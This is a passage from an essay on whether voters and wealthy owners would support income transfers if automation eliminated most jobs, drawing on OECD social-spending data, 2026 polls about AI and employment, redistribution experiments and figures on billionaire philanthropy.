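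Reciprocity is the hardest criterion to meet. People who lost their jobs halfway through a career could point to the taxes they had paid, but their children could not. Today, claimants without much of a work record can show that they are willing to work, and governments increasingly make them prove it. The OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*, which reviews recent savings in 39 countries and economies, reports that Korea now requires repeat claimants to report on their job search every two weeks instead of every four. In Finland, applicants for social assistance must look for full-time work. Such rules are partly about money, since a meta-analysis of 57 studies found that more generous unemployment insurance moderately prolongs unemployment. If the economy no longer needed anyone to return to work, that reason would disappear, but claimants would also lose their usual way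 of proving that they are not lazy.

But reciprocity might stop mattering. People resent freeloaders because someone else is doing the work, and after full automation nobody would be. Barnett and colleagues expect attitudes to adult work to change much as attitudes to child labour did. Farming families once needed their children to work from as young as five. As machines raised incomes, parents could afford to keep children out of work, schools expanded, and governments banned most child labour. People came to see childhood as a time for learning and play, and they no longer think of children as idle for not working.

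The comparison with children is helpful but incomplete. Parents pay most of the cost of raising their own children, and most children grow up to earn a living, while an adult who will never work would depend on strangers.

Qatar, which Barnett and colleagues also discuss, is a closer match in this respect. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of its workforce, yet only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits, including minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month from an early retirement age of 50. People can evidently come to feel entitled to a generous income even when others do most of the work. But the entitlement in Qatar is based on citizenship rather than reciprocity, and a similar entitlement based on group identity would help people without wages only if the owners of the machines regarded them as part of the same group.

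### While some people still have jobs

If machines had taken only some jobs, people who still worked could compare themselves with people who didn't. They might know that luck had partly decided who still had work. A translator might lose her living while a plumber kept his, though neither could have predicted it when they chose their trades.

Mollerstrom and Bhattacharya (2022) tested how people treat this kind of luck in large survey experiments in the United States and Sweden. A random draw decided which of two people would do a minute of extra work while the other waited. The worker also started with more money. Spectators knew that chance alone had decided who got to work, and they could redistribute the earnings.

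The spectators mostly ignored the role of chance. They left the workers with more money than the non-workers, and the difference more than made up for the effort of working. One reason was that spectators changed the original division less when someone had worked for the larger share. The results were very similar in the two countries, even though Sweden has a much larger welfare state.

People who lose their jobs early may get less help. In the voting model, transfers are most at risk while most voters still have wages. This experiment suggests that people with jobs may also feel entitled to keep more of their pay, even when they know they were lucky to have the work. But the stakes were tiny, since the non-workers lost only a minute's pay. People might be more generous to someone about to lose their home.

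Recessions give some idea of how opinions change when the losses are real. The political scientist Yotam Margalit followed a group of Americans through the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2011. Those who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending, but most of this extra support faded once their situation improved. If automation put people out of work permanently, their support would probably last. The study gives less reason to expect a change among people who keep their jobs.

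Governments quickly raised social spending during the Covid-19 pandemic. Figures in the OECD's *Social spending* show that public social spending in the average member country rose from 20 per cent of GDP in 2019 to 23 per cent in 2020. More than 80 per cent of this increase came from higher spending rather than from the fall in GDP. By 2022 it had fallen to about 20.5 per cent of GDP.

Hardly anyone could blame people for losing work when governments closed their workplaces during the pandemic, and almost every worker could imagine being next. The same might be true of automation. But people expected the pandemic to end, and a temporary payment to someone who will soon be working again is much easier to justify than one that may last for life.

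Ordinary unemployment benefits are designed for people who are expected to find work. The OECD reports that Belgium will now pay people less the longer they stay on benefits. The Slovak Republic is cutting its rate from 50 per cent to 40 per cent in the fourth month, 30 per cent in the fifth and 20 per cent in the sixth. Such rules make sense if people should be able to find a job within six months. They would reduce payments to people whose jobs no longer exist just as their savings ran out.

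### How much rich countries already spend

Rich countries nevertheless support many people who don't work. Among the 38 mostly rich members of the OECD, public social spending averaged 21 per cent of GDP in 2024 or the latest available year, according to the OECD's *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025). It ranged from 10 per cent in Mexico to 31.6 per cent in Austria, with the United States at 19.8 per cent. Some of this money pays for the health care of people with jobs, so people without work receive only part of it.

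The next table gives average spending on the main groups in 2023. It combines the figures for unemployment, sickness and disability with those in two companion OECD chapters, *Old-age pensions* and *Family and child benefits*. These figures follow a different accounting system from the 21 per cent total and leave out several countries, including the United States and Canada.

| Purpose | Share of GDP |
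|---|---|
| Old age and survivors | 9.4% |
| Sickness and disability | 5.9% |
| Families and children | about 2% |
| Unemployment | 1.6% |

Old age and health care together accounted for 71 per cent of spending on social benefits in the European Union in 2024, according to Eurostat figures that EUbusiness reports.

These amounts match van Oorschot's ranking, with old people first and unemployed people well behind. This is weak evidence that voters decide the amounts by deservingness, because there are also far more pensioners than unemployed people. Disability benefits are stronger evidence, because they are often more generous than unemployment benefits. The OECD also notes that Norway spends nearly six times as large a share of GDP on sickness and disability as Ireland does, a gap that health alone cannot explain. Spending may differ partly because some countries use disability schemes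 as a way out of the labour market. Governments could do the same for people who lose their jobs to machines, by moving them into a category that voters already consider deserving. This would probably work better for a 58-year-old lorry driver than for a healthy 20-year-old, whatever the payment was called.

Barnett and colleagues expect automation to expand such programmes because countries have consistently spent more on them as they grew richer. Across 17 countries with comparable figures, the OECD found that public social spending did rise over the long run, from 7.9 per cent of GDP in 1960 to 17.9 per cent in 2000. *How Expensive is the Welfare State*, another OECD paper, gives a rise from 16 per cent in 1980 to 21 per cent in 2005 for the OECD's members at the time.

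Barnett and colleagues say that the rise has been continuous, but the latest figure is still 21 per cent, partly because most of the countries that joined the OECD after 2005 spend less than average. The 30 earlier members now average about 22 per cent, so their spending has risen by roughly one percentage point in almost 20 years, much more slowly than before. The richest countries also don't always spend the most. Switzerland spends 16 per cent and Ireland 14.4 per cent, although Switzerland has unusually high private social spending.

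If output grew tenfold, social spending could replace people's wages without taking a larger share of the economy, because 21 per cent of output would be worth about twice as much as everything the economy produces now. But people would have to keep voting for that share. With the same growth and the same number of pensioners, a pension that rises only with prices would shrink to a tenth of its present share of GDP. A pension linked to wages could shrink even further, because wages would be falling. The OECD reports that Slovenia is already changing its formula so that pensions depend more on inflation and less on wages.

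Voters may consider old and disabled people deserving, but this does not fully protect them from cuts when money is short. According to the OECD's *Restoring Public Finances*, 89 per cent of member countries are taking measures in 2025 and 2026 to save money on social protection, health care or both. Denmark will raise its retirement age from 69 to 70 in 2040. The United Kingdom is cutting an important means-tested disability payment for new claimants from the equivalent of €112 a week to €58.

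Much of the pressure comes from ageing. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) reports that the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 people aged 20 to 64 rose from 22 in 2000 to 33 in 2025, and will reach 52 by 2050. Machines could relieve this pressure, since output would no longer depend on the number of workers. Today's cuts are therefore a poor guide to what governments would do if they could tax a much larger economy.

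### Would support for pensioners extend to everyone else?

Trammell and Ho see existing support for old and disabled people as a hopeful precedent, and they explain how redistribution could sustain itself even if the recipients do no work. If one rich person evades tax, the others in effect punish that person, because their taxes fund the courts and officials who collect the money. Each rich person keeps paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped.

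This shows that permanent transfers are possible, but the same mechanism could enforce almost any tax, including one that paid only for police and defence. Whether transfers would continue depends on why people support them now, and several reasons for supporting pensioners might not apply to everyone else.

People often see pensions as earned, but financially this is only partly true. In Italy, where public pensions cost about 16 per cent of GDP, Il Sole 24 Ore reports that contributions leave at least a quarter of the spending uncovered. The OECD notes that when governments expanded pensions in the 1960s and 1970s, retirees could receive more than they had paid in, and poorer people who hadn't had time to build up full rights received a subsidy. So voters will accept payments well beyond what someone has contributed. But nearly all of these pensioners had worked or raised a family, and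 voters may have accepted the payments because of a rough sense that pensioners had done their part. People who had never had the chance to work could not rely on that.

People also support pensions out of self-interest. Most young people expect to grow old, and many would otherwise have to support their parents, so a pension is partly insurance for the people who pay for it. The OECD's *Social policy* reports a survey of 27 countries in which 72 per cent of people wanted the government to do more to protect their security and only 5 per cent wanted it to do less. Workers who fear that a machine will take their jobs could likewise support transfers to the jobless as insurance. People who own enough capital to live on whatever happens would not have this reason, and under full automation they would be the ones paying.

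Old people also vote. According to the OECD, those aged 65 or over already make up a quarter of people aged 20 and over, and will make up about a third by 2050. If pensions survive mainly because of their votes, that is encouraging for people without wages, who would be an even larger group, but it isn't evidence of concern for others.

Finally, workers pay for most pensions. In a pay-as-you-go system, this year's contributions fund this year's pensions, and each generation of workers pays in the expectation that the next will do the same for them. If wages disappeared, so would these contributions. Governments would have to tax capital or consumption instead, and rich owners would gain little from a promise that someone else would support them in old age.

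Disabled people are a better test of concern, especially those who have been unable to work since birth. They have paid in little or nothing, they are too few to win elections on their own, and no healthy adult will ever be in their position, though anyone might have a disabled child. Support for them is hard to explain without some concern for people who cannot provide for themselves. That support still comes with moral conditions. Under a Danish agreement that the OECD describes, people convicted of serious crimes will lose several benefits, including a supplementary disability pension. And because disabled people are a small group, supporting them has never required taxpayers to give up much. After full automation nearly everyone would need support, although the machines would also have made it much cheaper relative to output.

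Under existing attitudes, healthy young adults who had never worked would have the weakest claim to help. They have no record of contributions, and voters are used to thinking that someone their age should get a job. Some governments already expect their families to provide for them. Since 2025, single 18- and 19-year-olds in New Zealand cannot claim certain unemployment and disability benefits if officials decide that their parents or caregivers can support them. After full automation, parents could not earn the money to support them, and every new generation would start adult life in the same position.

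## What do people want done if AI takes jobs?

Most research on deservingness concerns claimants in an economy with plenty of jobs, but pollsters have now begun to ask about people who lose their work to AI. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*, 71 per cent of American adults in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports similar expectations in Pew's survey of 37 countries, which also found pessimism about AI's effect on economic inequality.

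### Training and jobs before cash

The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) wants politicians in Washington, especially liberals, to prepare for a large economic shock. Its founding team includes the pollster David Shor. According to *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, the group hopes to lobby Congress for ideas it can show are popular. This gives it a reason to look for public support, but its method tests the policies more rigorously than a simple poll would.

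For CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), the firm Blue Rose Research tested 79 policies in a national survey. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, so +40 means 70 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against.

Sixty-one of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents. Forty-eight scored at least +15, which requires at least 57.5 per cent in favour, and the top 12 scored at least +40. Policies on jobs and training were significantly more popular than those on taxation, income support or public ownership. Basic income falls under income support, one of the less popular categories.

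Mentioning AI doesn't seem to have increased support for policies. Of the 48 policies that mentioned it, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the 31 that didn't, if CSAIP counted majorities the same way throughout. But many of the policies that didn't mention AI were familiar proposals, whereas few voters have had to think about a tax on AI.

A July 2026 poll gives clearer evidence about support for basic income. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked American voters about a tax on AI companies and varied what the money would pay for.

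| Use of the tax | Support |
|---|---|
| Training for displaced workers | 74% |
| A job creation programme | 74% |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | 70% |
| Universal basic income | 59% |

A majority still supports a basic income, but it is the least popular use of the money. Other polls suggest similar preferences. Fortune (2026) summarises a Milken Institute and Harris poll in which workers wanted "help navigating the transition, not a check to sit it out". They supported free training at community colleges, notice of layoffs, and wage insurance, which normally tops up the pay of someone who has to take a worse job. In slides on its own polling, Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes that voters want the government to protect them and keep the economy fair, not to hand out cheques.

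Most of these favourites work only if there are other jobs to move to. Retraining a translator as a bookkeeper doesn't help her if a machine does the bookkeeping for less than she needs to live on. Full automation would therefore make the most popular policies ineffective, leaving the less popular ones. CSAIP acknowledges part of this problem, warning that some policies large enough for the challenge would struggle to win public support.

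Cash payments do better when they aren't called a basic income. In early June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* gave 1,000 adults a list of ideas and evidently let them choose more than one. The most popular was taxing AI companies and data centres and paying the revenue to all Americans as an "AI dividend", which 39.9 per cent chose. Free retraining got 37.3 per cent and easier access to unemployment benefits 36.3 per cent. The margin of error was about three points, so the order of these three could easily be different. But a regular dividend for everyone is effectively a basic income, and it was at least level with retraining. Perhaps people associate "dividend" with a return on something they own and "basic income" with welfare.

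### A share of the machines

Some proposals would give the public a stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public wealth fund. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, an independent commission would oversee the fund, which Sanders expects to be worth nearly $7 trillion.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults about this idea between 18 and 29 June. Among a random half whose question didn't mention Sanders, 69 per cent were in favour, with support from 82 per cent of Democrats, 77 per cent of independents and 59 per cent of Republicans. When the question named Sanders, overall support was 64 per cent and Republican support 48 per cent.

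That is remarkable support for taking half of several very large companies. But $7 trillion is only about $20,000 per American, which at a 5 per cent return would pay each person about $1,000 a year. The fund would replace wages only if the companies became many times more valuable, as they might under full automation. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists objections that voters would hear in a real campaign, including property rights and the risk of discouraging investment. CSAIP's respondents did read counter-arguments, and they liked ownership policies less than jobs and training.

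Only one of these polls describes something close to full automation. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that when asked who should own the machines, people most often said every citizen should own an equal share. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters favoured private ownership somewhat more than Democrats did, but more Trump voters preferred broad sharing than private ownership.

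People give different reasons why AI's benefits should be shared. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations on AI, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries for theirs. Of these, 46 per cent chose the reason that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 per cent chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13 per cent chose the reason that companies had trained AI on people's data without their consent. In Europe, compensation was slightly ahead of shared knowledge, by 41 per cent to 39. The participants came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population.

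The reason given for redistribution matters for people who never get the chance to work. Compensation is owed to people who had a job and lost it, so it would not cover a child born after full automation. But that child has as good a claim to humanity's shared knowledge as anyone else. If voters accepted this claim, it could partly answer the objection that people without a work record have contributed nothing.

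People may also want a share without trusting the government to provide it. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked what people would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. But when it asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent wanted cash sent straight to people, and only 9 per cent wanted grants to governments or better public services. The organisation suspects that people want services but don't trust governments to run them, since 56 per cent of participants distrusted their own government. Corruption was the most common worry about such a fund.

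### A job or an income?

In the Blue Rose poll, Americans preferred a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, even if machines did almost all the work. Consistent Democratic voters leaned more towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs. Most people agreed that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Fewer than 30 per cent, even among the young, welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead.

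The Collective Intelligence Project found much the same. It asked people to choose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks. One guarantees everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions, and the other guarantees an income and makes work less central. Fifty-two per cent chose the jobs and 39 per cent chose the income. People who were struggling financially also preferred jobs, but those among them who disliked their current job split about evenly.

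Yet people are much less attached to work when the question is about their own job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. The survey offered workers a guaranteed income if they would quit, starting at 60 per cent of their current salary and rising in ten-point steps to 120 per cent. They would keep benefits such as health care and pensions.

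A slight majority would leave their jobs for 80 per cent of their salary or less, about 65 per cent would leave for 90 per cent, and about 75 per cent for their full salary. About a fifth refused even 120 per cent. The share who refused was similar across income groups, at 21 per cent among workers with low incomes, 18 per cent in the middle and 22 per cent at the top, so this group was not an elite with unusually pleasant jobs. Refusal was highest in India, at 29 per cent, compared with 16 to 18 per cent in the other three countries, but the Indian sample was online and mostly university-educated.

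Jacobs describes the choice with a formula. The smallest guaranteed income that would persuade someone to leave is

*T* = *M* + (*W* − *L*)/*v*

Here *M* is the person's salary, *W* is everything else they get from the job, such as purpose and companionship, *L* is what they would get from life without the job, and *v* is how much they value an extra unit of income. Someone who gets nothing but money from either option needs exactly their salary, while someone who loves the job needs more.

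Jacobs emphasises the people who would need more than their salary to leave their jobs, and concludes that a basic income could fail to make up for what they lose. But the formula also implies that most of the sample, who would leave for less than their salary, get more from life outside the job than from the job itself, apart from the pay. The formula may exaggerate this, because people who leave a job can still work elsewhere. Among people who mainly value work for status, 55 per cent said they would go on to other paid work or start a business.

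At least two explanations could reconcile this with the popularity of guaranteed jobs. One is that people may be defending work as it ought to be, rather than the jobs they have. Only 27 per cent of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants said their current job met their own definition of a good one, although 67 per cent thought it made a meaningful contribution to the world.

People can also want to leave their own jobs and still think that others should have to work. Some participants said they preferred jobs because payment without work would make people lazy or lead them to drink and drugs. About three-quarters of participants aged 56 to 65 agreed with one such statement, compared with 14 per cent of Buddhists. If many voters ask for jobs for this reason, they are making the familiar demand for reciprocity, which would persist even when nobody needed the work.

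Ramamurti thinks policymakers should respond by designing a workable jobs guarantee. After full automation, a machine could do the same work for less, so the wage would mostly be a transfer that required people to work. That might be wasteful, but it could be worthwhile if voters will pay people to work, for example as park wardens, but won't support them otherwise. It would presumably also suit the fifth who refused to leave work for any amount offered.

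### Concern, anger or self-interest?

Support for taxing AI firms doesn't show that people care about those who lose their jobs. A voter might want the dividend, resent the companies, or hope that the tax will slow automation and save jobs. None of these polls asked respondents to give up anything themselves. *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, from the Economic Security Project, which advocates redistribution, cites a Blue Rose poll that mentioned a sacrifice only by technology companies. In that poll, 58 per cent of voters wanted the government's top priority to be funding new jobs and basic needs for displaced workers, even if this limited those companies' profits.

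Some Americans are hostile to AI companies. When Verasight asked about the regulations these companies propose, only 9 per cent of Americans saw them as a genuine attempt to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies. But hostility alone can't explain the Data for Progress results. Someone who only wanted to hurt AI firms would support the tax whatever it paid for, but support varied by 15 points depending on where the money went.

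An experiment by Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, separates anger about profits from worry about jobs more directly. They surveyed people in 11 countries in spring 2024, varying the described effects of workplace AI on employment and firms' profits. People wanted the strictest rules when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. If they mainly resented companies that profit from layoffs, they should have wanted the strictest rules when firms gained most. Demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This held across the political spectrum, although people on the left wanted stricter rules overall. The experiment measured support for regulation rather than redistribution, but it suggests that many people would rather keep the jobs than punish the firms.

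Evidence of self-interest is mixed. Support for the Sanders plan was about the same at all levels of income and education, whereas the standard model of a selfish voter predicts more support among poorer people. This doesn't rule out self-interest, because the plan would cost most households nothing unless they own AI shares. Support was highest, at 81 per cent, among people aged 18 to 29, who own little and have the most years of wages to lose.

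Jacobs found another link to self-interest in questions that only the British participants answered. Jacobs grouped workers by what they valued most about working. Those who worked mainly for pay and benefits, about a third of the British workers in the analysis, were the most supportive of redistribution. This makes sense, because a cash payment can replace most of what they would lose with their jobs. But they were also the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions, so their answers may partly reflect a wider discontent.

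If self-interest were the main motive, telling people that machines threaten their jobs should make them want more redistribution. In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three survey experiments that tried this with American workers. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiments took place before the public had used anything like today's AI, so they are now mostly of historical interest, but they still give us reason not to assume that fear of automation leads to support for transfers.

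Older surveys seem to show otherwise. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) cites research in which workers at risk from automation tended to favour policies that compensate people for lost income. But these workers may differ from others in many ways that could explain their views, a problem a randomised experiment avoids. It is also possible that reading about a threat has little effect compared with living with one. Americans who lost their jobs in the financial crisis became more supportive of welfare.

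People who lose work to AI may not vote for redistribution. Jacobs notes that earlier waves of automation coincided with rising support for right-wing populist parties, many of which oppose larger transfers, and that welfare payments did little to prevent this. Jacobs thinks this is because cash doesn't restore lost purpose or standing. In the new survey, workers who expected AI to damage work in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more inclined to believe the system is rigged, and this link was stronger among those who valued their jobs for reasons other than pay. These are correlations, but they make it less safe to assume that a majority without wages would vote itself an income.

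The clearest sign of concern for others comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's questions about who should benefit first from a global fund. If the budget were limited, 55 per cent preferred giving more to fewer people in need over spreading the money thinly. Sixty-four per cent would begin in the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused the poverty there. Many of these participants were young city-dwellers with good internet connections, who would have received more under other rules. However, it is easy to be generous with a hypothetical fund, so these answers deserve less weight than the experiments in which people gave up real money.

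### From polls to votes

Swiss voters rejected a basic income by 76.9 per cent to 23.1 per cent in a national referendum on 5 June 2016, on a turnout of about 47 per cent. The proposal would have written an unconditional income into the constitution, leaving parliament to decide the amount and how to pay for it. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and a quarter of that for each child. The government opposed it, mainly because of the cost and the fear that people would work less.

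When Switzerland rejected a basic income in 2016, most Swiss adults who wanted a job had one, so voters were weighing an uncertain payment against a tax on wages they already received. The result is weak evidence of how people would vote if those wages disappeared. But it shows that a country can reject a basic income even though many of its voters would probably gain from one.

The later Swiss referendum on taxing capital income is a better guide to how far opinion can move during a campaign. Among people with an opinion, support fell by about 15 points between the early polls and the vote. If support for the policies CSAIP tested fell as much, one with a score of +40 would still win with about 55 per cent, while one with a score of +15 would lose with about 42. CSAIP's respondents had already read an argument against each policy, so support might fall less. But that argument was only a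 sentence or two, and a campaign paid for by some of the richest companies in the world could move opinion further.

Party loyalty would also affect people's views. Naming one senator lowered Republican support for the public fund by 11 points, from a clear majority to just under half. If every proposal to share AI's profits came to be seen as Democratic, much of the agreement between the parties could disappear before a vote.

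Most countries decide such questions in parliament, where politicians have so far shown little interest in compensation. Chueri and Törnberg used language models to classify about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, less than 1 per cent of speeches dealt with AI and work. The table shows how often politicians who discussed the subject mentioned each kind of response.

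| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Encouraging adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including basic income | 2.3% |

The last figure slightly understates interest in redistribution, because the researchers counted robot taxes as regulation. There was little discussion of compensation, and almost all of it came from the left. Radical-right parties, which tend to do well among workers exposed to automation, mostly joined the mainstream right in promoting AI. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to favour adoption.

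Politicians may be waiting because mass unemployment hasn't arrived, so there are no mass job losses to compensate yet. If it did arrive, they could act quickly, as they did in the pandemic. For now, few parties offer a share of the machines to the voters who tell pollsters they want one.

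## How generous are the rich, and how much generosity would be enough?

If parliaments don't tax the owners of machines, people without wages will have to live on what the owners choose to give them. Even where voters want a tax, rich people may have more influence over it than anyone else. The attitudes of people who are or soon will be rich therefore matter more than those of the average participant in an experiment. Rich people are hard to recruit, so some researchers have studied students who are likely to become rich.

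### What future executives and rich Americans consider fair

Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, ran an experiment much like the one in the United States and Norway, with 271 MBA students at Cornell University as spectators. It had the same three versions: a lottery, performance, and a lottery in which half of any money moved was lost. The researchers recruited in compulsory classes, which made it less likely that only unusually public-spirited students would take part, but 67 of the 338 who started left before making a choice.

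Cohn, Jessen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (2023), with 465 Americans from the richest 5 per cent and 417 from the general population. The rich participants had household incomes above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets. The table's figures for both groups come from an earlier version of the study, *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (2019). The inequality scale again runs from 0 to 1.

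| | Cornell MBA students | Richest 5% | Other Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality left after a lottery | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Inequality left when performance decided | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Inequality left after a costly lottery | 0.64 | not tested | not tested |
| *Estimated fairness views* | | | |
| Egalitarian | 9.9% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Meritocratic | 22.6% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Libertarian | 23.2% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
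| None of these | 44.3% | 6.7% | 9.6% |

The rich accepted more inequality than other Americans and were twice as likely to be libertarians. But 70 per cent of them split a lottery prize equally, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else.

The MBA students seem much less egalitarian, though the comparison is shaky. Preuss and colleagues combined four studies of the general American population and found an average inequality of 0.29 after a lottery, slightly more than the rich people in the table left. The four results vary widely, and the students' 0.43 is clearly higher than two of them but statistically indistinguishable from the other two. Details of the experiment may matter about as much as the participants' wealth.

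The MBA students differed most clearly from other Americans in how they reacted to waste. When redistribution destroyed money, the students left 0.21 points more inequality, while a representative American sample in an equivalent experiment left only 0.01 more. Undergraduates at Cornell's business school reacted in almost the same way as the MBA students. Trammell and Patel's argument that redistribution will get easier once nobody has to work may therefore persuade future executives, even if it sways few other voters. A tax on capital might still put those executives off.

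### Are elites more selfish?

Fisman and colleagues studied how elites share their own money, whereas a spectator gives away someone else's. They had 208 Yale Law School students divide money with a stranger at varying exchange rates, and compared the students with 309 Americans aged 40 or under, as The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) describes. In Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill*, Fisman says that more than 30 per cent of the law students kept nearly everything in every choice, about twice the share in the wider sample.

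The law students were also more likely to favour a larger total for themselves and the stranger combined, with almost 80 per cent leaning that way compared with just under half of the wider sample. Someone who cares only about this total gives everything away when each dollar given becomes $10 for the stranger, and nothing when it becomes 10 cents. More than 90 per cent of the students were Democrats, yet they cared more about the total than the Republicans in the wider sample did.

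The finding about selfishness has not held up well. Nax and colleagues repeated the study and report in *Are elites really less fair-minded?* that elites had originally played interactive versions of the game, while other Americans had played a standard dictator game. When both groups played the standard game, the replication found no significant difference between classes, and any difference went the other way. The elite preference for a larger total is more believable, because the Cornell experiment found something similar with a different method.

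Cohn and colleagues also found no sign that rich people are more selfish. Participants in the top 5 per cent said they gave 6.5 per cent of their income to charity, compared with 4.3 per cent for everyone else. Yet when asked whether the top income tax rate should be lower or higher, on a scale from −2 (much lower) to 2 (much higher), they averaged −0.37, compared with 0.11 for other Americans. They trusted the government about as much as others did, so distrust doesn't explain the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *What the wealthy consider 'fair' may not be equal to others* (2023), views about fairness explain up to a third of the gap.

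The donations are self-reported and may be exaggerated. But people can consistently give more to charity while opposing a tax. A rich person can feel sorry for someone poor, want to help, and still think that the money is theirs to give. Owners like this would donate when asked but vote against compulsory giving.

People who had made their own fortunes accepted the most inequality, while those born into wealth had much the same views as the general public. This may be because success changes people's views, or because people who accept inequality are more likely to start businesses. If the pattern holds for machine owners, people who lost their wages early would depend on founders, who would be less willing to redistribute than the heirs who eventually replace them.

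### When the other person is poor

Most of these experiments involve two strangers whose circumstances look alike. Rich people may behave differently when the other person clearly needs the money. In a 2015 study, Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy gave Dutch millionaires €100 to divide with a person on a low income. On average they passed on about €70, far more than people usually give in dictator games, though €100 means very little to a millionaire. They gave less when the other person could reject the offer, so fear of refusal doesn't explain their generosity.

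In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) tested rich and poor households in a Dutch city that didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers delivered envelopes addressed to someone else to 180 households with an average wealth of about €2.5 million and 180 averaging about €27,000. Each semi-transparent envelope contained a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank card that only the grandson could use.

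| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |
| Bank card | 86% | 48% |

The banknote was more tempting to people who were short of money. Poor households returned fewer envelopes as more weeks passed since payday, while rich households showed no such trend. An earlier version of the paper, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop's *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor* (2017), concluded that once the researchers allowed for these pressures, the two groups had the same social preferences and the rich simply had more money. The published version still finds a 31-point gap for the bank card after such adjustments and does not settle the cause.

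Neither version suggests that rich people care less about others. But returning an envelope takes about three minutes, and its contents already belong to someone else, so the experiment is better evidence that rich people are honest than that they would give up part of a fortune.

Extreme inequality might change how generous the rich are. *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous* (Côté, House and Willer, 2015) reported that inequality reduces their generosity, but a replication published in 2024 did not reproduce the result. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* reports the opposite. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting what would happen at levels of inequality that no modern country has experienced.

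### What the very rich give now

Small experiments don't show what people do with real fortunes. Randall (2026), in *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*, reports that donations by America's ultra-wealthy, usually defined as people worth at least $30 million, have risen 43 per cent since 2022.

The increase is impressive, but their wealth is growing by far more than they give. *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* (Mark, 2026) reports that the 400 richest Americans gained $1.4 trillion in a year, or 21 per cent, which implies a total of about $8.1 trillion. Even if these 400 people had made all $107 billion of the donations from the ultra-wealthy, they would have given 1.3 per cent of their wealth and under 8 per cent of the year's gain. The true figures must be lower, because many of the donors are not among the 400.

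The donors also don't bear the whole cost of their gifts. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, a report critical of large-scale philanthropy, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) calculate that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar that an ultra-wealthy American donates.

The wages of the bottom four-fifths of American households total roughly $4 trillion a year. Donations from the ultra-wealthy would replace about a fortieth of that, even if every dollar went to people who had lost their wages. All American giving, including small donations, bequests and gifts from companies, came to $617 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). That would replace less than a sixth of those wages, and much of it goes to churches, universities and hospitals.

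Averages also hide large differences between people. Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*, reports that Soros has given away an estimated 76 per cent of his fortune without signing the public pledge that many other billionaires have signed. Americans gave $19.2 billion in "megagifts" in 2025, a third of it from MacKenzie Scott. Fore (2026), in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy 'very hard,' Americans gave a record*, notes that Musk, whose companies build AI and robots, calls philanthropy "very hard".

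These differences matter more as wealth becomes more concentrated. Just 29 people hold more than a quarter of the $15.1 trillion that the world's billionaires own, up from 7 per cent in 2017, according to *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026). If a few dozen people owned most of the machines, the average generosity of thousands of rich people would be a poor guide to how those few would behave. The amount given to charity could depend on whether the largest owner gave like Soros or gave almost nothing.

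### Promises from AI founders

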